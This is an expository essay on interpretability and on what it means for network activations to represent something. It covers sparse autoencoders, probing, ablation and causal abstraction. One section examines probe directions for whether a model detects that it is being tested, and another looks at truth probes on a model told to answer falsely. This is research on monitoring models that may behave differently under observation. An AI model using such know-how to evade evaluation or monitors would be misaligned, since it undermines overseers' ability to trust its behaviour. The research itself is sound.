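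Klein doesn't deny that transformers represent grammatical structure, since a network could represent a tree without having vehicles that are organised as a tree. A photograph of a family tree, for example, shows who descends from whom, but adding a cousin to it doesn't make the other branches move. Klein also admits that later positions might hold the structure of the whole sentence so far, and objects mainly that there is no obvious mechanism for this. That objection is rather weak, since each position has a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and attention heads can fill it with information from all the earlier positions. Still, a probe on the vector for "fish" would find no difference between the two sentences, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't represent the difference when its vehicle is a few words further on.

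### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most searches for vehicles look for directions, and the superposition hypothesis explains why these are hard to find. It proposes that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An activation vector x with n entries is then a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than n, and most of the strengths a are zero for any given input.

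A layer can hold more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them are active together. For example, two neurons can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −½, which a threshold at zero removes. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, they interfere, and the reading for each drops to ½. Each neuron in such a layer takes part in many directions, which would explain a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean.

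A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure. Researchers collect activation vectors from the language model, train the autoencoder on them and then interpret what it finds. The autoencoder converts each vector x into a much longer list z and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list:

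z = f(Wₑx + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d z + b_d

In the standard version, training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W_d is a candidate direction, and the matching entry of z is its strength. Researchers call these directions features, in the vehicle sense of the word, and label them from the passages where they are most active, often with the help of another language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The loss does not depend on whether later layers use the directions.

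### Feature splitting and the "One True Decomposition"

The number of features depends on the size of the autoencoder. When Bricken and colleagues increased it from 512 entries to over 131,000, features split into families. One feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three with subtler roles. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that the smaller pieces are often not basic either. Further autoencoders, trained on the directions that a first autoencoder found, often break a feature down into several others, which resemble the features of smaller autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that changing only the random starting values can also change which features are learned, although earlier work had found one common type of autoencoder to be stable.

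The same paper mentions a case where an autoencoder has a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive for "lion". This looks like a misrepresentation if the feature's content is "starts with L", but it is no error if the content is "starts with L but is not 'lion'". This is the disjunction problem again, but here the autoencoder may have created it. The language model's own activations could still carry the first letter of "lion", and the apparent mistake would come from how the researcher divided them up.

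Much of this worry rests on an assumption that Williams and colleagues call the "One True Decomposition". They prefer the pluralist view that biologists already take of organs, cells and molecules. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

Pluralism handles the base64 case well. One broad feature and three narrow ones can both be accurate, just as a map of Europe and a map of Belgium can. Pluralism works less well for differences that come from random starting values, because those don't correspond to any difference in purpose. Pluralists can accept several divisions that cut across one another, but each must predict what happens when someone intervenes. Otherwise pluralists would have to accept any set of directions.

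### Autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a set of directions can look meaningful. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labeled each feature, and the researchers measured how well the label predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. When the researchers instead gave a trained model fresh random vectors in place of its usual word vectors, the labels did little better than chance.

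The likely reason is that text itself is sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network can preserve this pattern without any training. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. So the result doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. But it does make a good label weak evidence of a learned representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state has content only if training kept it because of the information it carried. On that view, no feature of an untrained network has content, however well its label fits.

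Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. They first made artificial activation vectors with 100 entries, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions that carry content.

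Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, while keeping each direction close to its random starting point. Labels fitted these features almost as well as those of ordinary autoencoders (0.88 against 0.90), and edits to facts such as which country Paris is in worked about equally well (0.73 against 0.72). However, the directions could still move considerably. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a target at right angles to that start. When the directions were frozen completely, the score for edits fell to around 0.6. This suggests that learning the directions does help, but that nearly random directions still do far better on the standard measures than one would expect.

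### Noël's 36 prompt pairs

Researchers can also find a direction without an autoencoder. They run a model on prompts that have some property and on prompts that lack it, then subtract the second group's average activation vector from the first's. Several research teams have used this method to look for a model's sense that it is being tested, and to ask whether larger models have more of it. Two published studies disagreed about whether the measure rises or falls with model size. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked how much such results depend on the wording of the prompts.

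Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was identical throughout. Each pair gave one direction per layer for each model. Noël then used the direction to sort 400 other prompts, labelled as testing or deployment, and recorded how far its accuracy was from chance at the best layer. (Accuracy here is the probability that a random testing prompt ranks above a random deployment prompt, so chance is 0.5.) These are the scores for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model when the evaluation introduction, about a monitored trial, stayed the same and only the ordinary-use introduction changed:

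| Ordinary-use introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the correlation is with the logarithm of size. Across all 36 pairs, it ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A correlation over four points could easily be noise, but when Noël split the 400 prompts into halves and recomputed the trends, the two sets of 36 slopes had a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. The trend therefore depends largely on the prompt pair, and a researcher can make awareness of testing seem to rise or fall with size by choosing the wording.

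The directions also differed between prompt pairs. Two directions built from the same pair on separate halves of the task items were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of about 0.37, or an angle of roughly 68 degrees. Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. In two other model families, that share was larger but still small, at 3.2% and 13.1%. Much of the remaining variance arose because different prompt pairs ranked the models differently, so adding prompt pairs would help, but adding test items would make little difference.

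The 400 test prompts were also flawed because the testing prompts were multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two almost perfectly (0.993). Noël also built directions after randomly flipping the labels, a version of the control tasks used for probes, and these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the scores in one of the published studies. A high score could therefore reflect a prompt's format.

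These results count against comparing models with a direction from a single pair of prompts. They don't show that the models fail to represent being tested, and Noël limits the claim to the measure. The 0.8% is a share of the variation in a score, not a measure of how much a model's behaviour depends on such a representation. A cosine of 0.37 is also well above what we would expect for unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and about 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the pairs. That common part might be the vehicle for "this is a test", or it might reflect something else the evaluation introductions share, such as talk of supervisors and scores. A model might also have separate vehicles for exams, safety trials and monitored sessions. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have to intervene on the common part and see whether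 the model starts to behave as it does under test.

Researchers use the same subtraction to find directions for truthfulness. Someone building a lie detector this way could first compute the direction from several differently worded sets of sentences and check whether the results point the same way.

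## Testing whether a state carries information, is used and can be wrong

A direction that comes out much the same under several wordings is a good candidate for a vehicle, but researchers still need to test whether it has the content their label gives it. Harding bases a procedure for testing this on three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept in some form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the same conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* to determine when a pattern of activations counts as a representation.

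### The three criteria

Harding starts from a system S that performs a task D. The task consists of a set of inputs s and a measure of how good each output is. Harding calls the part of S before the activation vector h(s) the encoder, and the part after it the decoder:

h(s) = S_Enc(s)
S(s) = S_Dec(h(s))

In a language model, the encoder might be the first ten layers and the decoder all the later ones. The hypothesis is about a property Z with a finite list of labels, such as "singular" and "plural". For each input s, p_Z(s) is the true distribution over these labels, which usually gives one of them a probability of 1.

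Harding proposes that the activations for the whole task represent Z if they carry information about Z (Information), S uses that information to perform D (Use), and an activation vector could in principle misrepresent Z for its input (Misrepresentation). Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

An invented network makes the tests easier to follow. It completes sentences such as "Today the keys on the table …" with "are", "is", "were" or "was". Its activation vector has only two entries, h = (n, t), and each is always 1 or −1. The hypothesis is that n represents the number of the subject, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The other entry, t, goes with tense, with 1 for present and −1 for past. We also know how the decoder works, as a real researcher would not. It computes

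P(plural verb) = σ(3n)
P(present-tense verb) = σ(3t)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and multiplies the two. For the sentence about the keys, h = (1, 1), so both probabilities are 0.953 and "are" gets 0.907.

### Information: probes and control tasks

For this test, a probe g_Z returns a probability for each label, and its loss is the cross-entropy (the penalty it pays for giving the true label a low probability). If its average loss on new inputs is low enough, Harding counts Information as met. The reason is that the mutual information between Z and h is

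I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss can't be smaller than that remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information.

In the example, suppose that singular and plural subjects are equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For each sentence, a probe that reads n gives one label a probability of 0.953, and that label is right for 96% of new sentences. The probe's average loss is then about 0.24 bits, so the activations carry at least about 0.76 bits of information about number.

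But a probe is itself a trained model, and it may succeed by learning the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

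Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on real tags, but it also did almost as well on random tags, which have nothing to do with grammar. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

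That explanation also shows a weakness of control tasks. If an activation vector makes the word easy to identify, it also makes the random tags easier to memorise, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that extracts the property through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite.

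Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with word identity directly. They train one probe on a baseline B, such as the vector for the word before the network has processed its context, and another on B and h together. They credit h only with the improvement:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Ordinary probing of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information added by context remains much deeper into the network.

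Hewitt and colleagues also explain why mutual information alone is too weak a standard. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does, though nobody can extract it without the key. Harding responds by admitting only probes that are plausible stand-ins for the decoder. They might have to be linear, for example, and no larger than their success requires. Control tasks can then identify probes that are poor stand-ins because they could succeed by memorising a label for each word, which the decoder presumably doesn't do.

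A good control task has to preserve any shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe might merely detect position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

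### Use: removing one thing and leaving the rest

Harding's test for Use is to remove the information about Z, leave h(s) otherwise unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. Both halves of this are difficult. Nobody knows how the decoder extracts the information, so Harding again relies on probes. An intervention a reduces the information if it makes every successful, plausible probe less certain:

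H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s)))

To leave everything else unchanged, the intervention must also barely affect successful probes for any other property Y:

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Harding calls an intervention that meets both conditions an "ablate" intervention. No experiment can check every probe and every property, so researchers train several probes for Z and control for the rival properties they can think of.

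In the example, setting n to 0 meets both conditions, at least for number and tense. The number probe drops to 50–50, and the tense probe doesn't change. The outputs for "Today the keys on the table …" are then as follows:

| Activation vector | are | is | were | was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), unchanged | 0.907 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| (0, 1), number removed | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
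| (0, 0), number and tense removed | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With grammatical number removed, the network's output no longer distinguishes "are" from "is" but still favors the present tense, as the hypothesis predicts. Harding requires the output to degrade "in an expected way" because a switch from "are" to "was" would also make the output worse, without showing that the network had used number as such.

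Removing information isn't enough to show that a network uses it. In the last row, setting both entries to 0 lowers the probability of "are" even further, but that isn't stronger evidence that the network uses number. The same change would also worsen the output of a network that chose its verbs by tense alone and ignored n. A researcher who hadn't checked the tense probe would wrongly conclude that such a network was using number.

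A negative result can mislead too, especially when h comes from an early layer. Other parts of the network may compensate for the missing information and hide the effect. The intervention may also push h(s) so far from its usual values that the network behaves strangely for unrelated reasons.

### Why null-space projection can remove too much

One popular way to remove information is iterative null-space projection. Researchers train a linear probe for Z and project every activation vector into the probe's null space, which removes the part of the vector that the probe responds to. They then train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Elazar and colleagues used this in their amnesic probing method, which measures how much worse a language model performs without a given property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes that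 Elazar's group found that a probe's success at reading a property need not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

Harding objects that the method can remove too little, since a non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards and the decoder may be able to as well. It can also remove too much, because if the directions for two properties aren't at right angles, removing one also removes part of the other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks carry more properties than their activation vectors have entries, so some of these directions can't be at right angles.

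Suppose the number probe in the example had learned the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), because most of the plural subjects in its training sentences came with present-tense verbs. Projection would then turn (1, 1) into (−0.12, 0.16). The probability that the tense probe assigns to the present would fall from 0.95 to 0.62, and past-tense verbs would receive 38% of the probability. The network would perform worse, but the researcher couldn't tell how much of the loss came from number and how much from tense. Because the state has only two entries, a second round of projection would reduce it to (0, 0).

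Elazar and colleagues compared their projections with random ones that removed the same number of dimensions. This rules out the possibility that any damage of that size would have had the same effect, but it doesn't separate number from tense. Harding suggests changing the activation vector in small steps to reduce a loss that includes the properties to be protected:

L(h′) = CE(q, g_Z(h′)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h′))

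Here CE is cross-entropy, h is the original vector and h′ is the altered one. The first term moves the prediction of the probe for Z towards a target q, which could be 50–50. The other terms penalise changes in the predictions of probes for other properties, and each λ_Y sets the weight given to property Y. Harding still thinks that null-space projection gives rough evidence of use, but it can't show that the hypothesised property made the difference rather than one confounded with it.

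### Misrepresentation: correcting the state

For the third criterion, Harding defines a "modify" intervention, which moves the predictions of every plausible probe for Z towards a chosen distribution q, again without disturbing other properties:

D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(h(s)))

An intervention is "correct" if q is the true distribution p_Z(s). According to Harding's test, h(s) misrepresents Z if correcting it in this way improves the output in an expected way. Use should be tested on inputs that the network handles well, but the test for misrepresentation requires inputs on which it fails.

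Suppose the invented network completes "Today the people in the room …" with "is". A researcher finds that n is −1, perhaps because "people" doesn't end in "s". Changing n to 1 and leaving t alone reduces the divergence from the true label from 4.40 bits to 0.07 and raises the probability of "are" from 0.045 to 0.907. This supports the explanation that the network treated "people" as a singular noun. If n had already been 1, the researcher would have had to look for the mistake in the decoder, which might have matched the verb to "room". The same test applies to Harding's suggestion that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb.

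It would be easier to copy in the activation vector from a similar sentence about several people, which is a simple interchange intervention. Harding points out that this assumes the network represented the other sentence correctly, but the test is supposed to establish whether it represents such sentences correctly.

### A transformer that works out digits in other bases

In language it's often hard to say which intermediate properties a network ought to compute. Arithmetic is easier, and Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with an explicit formula. Their transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must output the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

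y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For example, 255 in base 16 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the answer is 15 for both D = 0 and D = 1. The formula suggests an algorithm: compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from scratch on numbers below 1,000 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base held out of training.

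Linear probes found every value in the formula, as measured by R², the share of the variation in a value that the probe predicts. At the token for D, R² was 1.00 for Bᴰ and 0.96 for both N/Bᴰ and its rounded-down version. R² for the final answer was 0.94, late in the network and at an output position. Linear predictions made directly from N, B and D did much worse, with R² from 0.25 to 0.50. These results could suggest that the network follows the formula step by step.

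However, the intermediate values were already substantially readable in untrained networks of the same design. For N/Bᴰ, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. Being able to read a value from a network therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it, as with the sparse autoencoders that Heap and colleagues trained on networks with random weights.

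Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the token for D, first by blocking attention from those positions to that token at different layers. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but extending the block to layer 1 reduced it to 35.06%. The network therefore depends mostly on what the output positions take from the token in the early layers. This could still be the intermediate values, because probes can read them in early layers too.

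The more telling test replaced what the output positions read from the token for D, at every layer, with its counterpart from a second prompt. If they were reading N/Bᴰ, a second prompt with a different N should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did one with a different B. When only D differed, the networks gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time, so the output positions were using D itself. They weren't using Bᴰ from that token either, although a probe could read it perfectly. For any D above 0, a different B gives a different Bᴰ, which would have changed the answer if they had been using it.

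The state at the token for D carries information about N/Bᴰ, but the output positions don't use it, so by Harding's criteria it doesn't represent the quotient. A search for the connections the networks need found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. With about a fifth of the possible connections, the networks were still right 93.40% of the time. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the networks may still compute a quotient there.

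### Other gaps between reading and use

This kind of gap can also appear inside a probe. Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They then ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how much small changes in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

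Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13% of the statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On statements not used to choose the features, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5% for slightly larger sets. So most of the features that the probe weighs heavily have little effect on the answer.

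It's less clear that the other features carry information about truth. In a sample of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues say these features supply evidence for "True", which the model loses when they are removed. But if a model is trying to answer incorrectly, evidence that a statement is true should lead it to say "False". The features may simply promote the word "True". Harding's requirement that outputs change in an expected way helps us notice this possibility.

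Models differ in how much they use the information that probes can read from their states. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four language models encode which category a thing belongs to. In two Llama models, probes recovered the category relatively well, and the directions they found were relatively effective at changing the words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, probes could often recover the category, but the directions had only a weak effect on the predicted words. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap for causal questions. A probe can read from a model's activations which of two things causes the other, even though the model's yes-or-no answers fail to express it.

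A network can also use a state even when probes recover little information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the tokens for the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer. A researcher who tests for information first and discards whatever fails could therefore miss states that affect the answer. Patching alone can't show whether a token carries the count or only some signal that later layers need to compute it.

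### Whether the possibility of error is a separate requirement

Harding's third criterion is the most disputed. Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* offers four conditions that together are enough for representation, and none of them involves error. The state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

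Yetman's reason is that a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself. A driver who has an accurate map of Toronto but lines it up with the compass the wrong way round will get lost every time. To explain why, we have to mention how the driver uses the map.

This is true of the map, but it's less of a problem for networks. The map still shows Toronto correctly because its makers and ordinary readers have settled how to read it, whereas nobody has settled how to read an activation vector. If every later layer treated a certain state as "turn right", it would be odd to say that the state meant "turn left" and that those layers always misread it.

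Yetman also makes a stronger objection, that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps with any journey across the city, not only the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, if n in the invented network represents the number of the subject, it should also affect whether a later pronoun is "it" or "they". A researcher can respond by running the tests on several tasks, and success on all of them would be better evidence than a larger effect on one.

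Others accept that representations can be wrong but doubt that this belongs on the list of criteria. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that information and use determine content, while the possibility of misrepresentation is more like a condition of adequacy on a theory of content. A theory on which no state could be wrong would be a bad theory, but that doesn't give an experimenter a third thing to measure. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose their own criteria for beliefs and call Harding's third criterion redundant for their purposes, because a model that has a representation of truth can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value.

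Harding keeps the criterion because researchers want to explain a network's failures, usually so they can fix them, as well as its successes. Showing that a network uses information about grammatical number helps explain why it gets most verbs right, but not why it wrote "is" after "people". Explaining that error requires the idea that a particular state was wrong, and a way to check whether it was.

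These positions are closer than they look, because Harding's criterion and Harding's test have different requirements. The criterion requires only that error be possible in principle. Once a state has met the first two criteria, a researcher can usually satisfy this one by setting the state to a false label and watching the network act accordingly, so Herrmann and Levinstein's point applies well beyond beliefs. The test checks whether a given state was wrong on a given input, which the first two criteria can't establish. It also requires real errors to correct, and two of Darade and Thorat's three networks made none on the held-out combinations.

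The third test also fails to exclude mere causes such as Ramsey's firing pin, which already passes the first two. Suppose a rifle's task is to fire when, and only when, someone pulls the trigger, and it goes off when dropped. The pin moved although nobody had pulled the trigger, and holding it back would have improved the result. Taken literally, Harding's test implies that the pin misrepresented the trigger. The three criteria give no reason to reject this description of the pin or this choice of task, so anyone who finds the conclusion absurd needs a reason from elsewhere.

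### The experimenter's choice of property

The researcher chose the property Z before running any of these tests. Chalmers makes a related complaint about probing, which requires researchers to choose the propositions in advance, use a separate probe for each, and have examples for which they already know whether the proposition is true. Harding also stipulates the task D, to avoid the debate about whether a network's states have content independently of human interpretation.

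In the invented network, n was −1 for "people". Suppose that n is 1 whenever the subject ends in "s" and −1 otherwise. A probe for "the subject ends in s" would be right every time, compared with 96% for "the subject is plural". If n represents the spelling, it was correct about "people", and the "correct" intervention made it false, although it improved the verb. The ablation of n, which seemed to affect nothing else, also removed the information about spelling. It passed the control condition only because nobody had trained a probe for that property.

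The choice of verb depends on number and not on spelling, which is a reason to prefer "plural". But that reason depends on the choice of task, which also has to be justified. Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties a state represents if no intervention can change the information it carries about one without changing the information it carries about the other. Truth is harder to separate from its rivals than number is from spelling. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a usable test set has to consist of settled, unambiguous facts, and in such a set "true" and "true and easy to verify online" apply to the same sentences.

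## Reading a network as an algorithm over represented variables

The tests for information and use each check a single property chosen by the researcher. A researcher can also propose a whole algorithm, with several variables and rules for combining them, and test whether the network implements it. This leaves less freedom in interpreting the network than a single label does, because each variable has to fit with the others. The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

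### The algorithm and the network as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a neural network, the variables are the activations and the rules come from the weights. One can write an algorithm in the same form, with far fewer variables, each of which a person can understand.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiles, and also for a diamond and a circle shown with a smile and a frown. The answer is "no" for two diamonds shown with a smile and a frown.

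An obvious algorithm codes each object as 0 or 1. If same(a, b) is 1 when a equals b and 0 otherwise, the algorithm is

B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)
C = same(B₁, B₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the shapes, A₃ and A₄ are the faces, and C is the answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a small hand-built network for the task. For inputs x₁ to x₄, its first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
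h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the shapes match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If not, one of them is 1. With d₁ = h₁ + h₂ and d₂ = h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers amount to

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

and the answer is "yes" when y is 0. (The 0.99 terms have to be negative for the network to solve the task.)

An alignment pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network and translates that part's activations into a value of the variable. Here B₁ goes with h₁ and h₂ together, and is 1 when they are equal. B₂ goes with h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and C is 1 when y is 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that every alignment of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables (here, the second layer), merging variables (h₁ with h₂), and merging values, as when (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different".

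The algorithm H is a causal abstraction of the network L if interventions at the two levels agree:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Applying i to the network and then translating the result must give the same values as applying ω(i) to the algorithm.

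### Interchange interventions

Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the activations thought to represent one of the algorithm's variables from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers compute the output. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

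Both pairs match in the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), but the shapes differ in the source input (0, 1, 0, 0). In the algorithm, copying B₁ = 0 into the base run gives C = same(0, 1) = 0, or "no". In the network, copying h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 sets d₁ to 1 and leaves d₂ at 0. The output y is then 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which also means "no".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two outputs agree. For this alignment it is 100%. If a researcher had instead aligned B₁ with h₁ alone, the swap above would replace a 0 with a 0, and the network would still output "yes". Over all 256 combinations of base and source, the accuracy for B₁ would be 69%, even though the network never makes a mistake on the task. A low score can therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong or only that the researcher aligned it with the wrong parts of the network.

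### Content from a variable's role

Causal abstraction also suggests what the parts of the network represent. Assume that x₃ and x₄ represent the two faces and that y represents the answer. Then h₃ and h₄ together play the same role in the network as B₂ does in the algorithm, and Geiger, Harding and Icard take them to represent what B₂ represents, that the faces match. They meet two of Harding's criteria, because they carry information about whether the faces match and the network uses this information, since changing the activations changes the answer as changing B₂ would.

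The assumption about inputs and outputs matters because a variable's role can fix the content of intermediate states only if something else has already fixed the content of the inputs and outputs. The same network could compare two pairs of coins, and the alignment would be exactly the same.

Misrepresentation is harder to account for, because whether a state is wrong can depend on which algorithm we use to interpret the network. Suppose a trained network behaves like the algorithm except when it sees a smile next to a smirk. The part of the network that corresponds to B₂ then takes the value for "match", and the network gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresented the faces as matching. But a second algorithm, in which B₂ is 1 if the faces match or are a smile next to a smirk, fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm B₂ had the right value.

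This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements the second algorithm. To call the smirk case an error, we must prefer the first algorithm despite its poorer fit. They suggest that the first algorithm may be simpler and predict more, or that the larger system may tend to correct the odd answer. These are reasonable grounds, but interchange intervention accuracy doesn't measure any of them. If an alignment scores 95%, we can't tell from the score alone whether the remaining 5% comes from the network's errors or from faults in the researcher's hypothesis.

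### Abstraction under translation

In trained networks, an algorithm's variables seldom line up with separate neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "and". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Its output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

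Suppose we align the first input's truth value with h₁, and use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, the swap makes both values true, so the output is "true". In the network, the swap gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the output is "false".

The network does encode the two truth values separately, but its weights rotate them 20 degrees from the h₁ and h₂ axes. If we rotate (h₁, h₂) back, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true".

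Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such rotations. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation so that swaps in the rotated coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied it to networks trained to compare two pairs. In the first layer, alignments with groups of neurons reached an accuracy of at most 0.73, while the best rotation reached 1.00.

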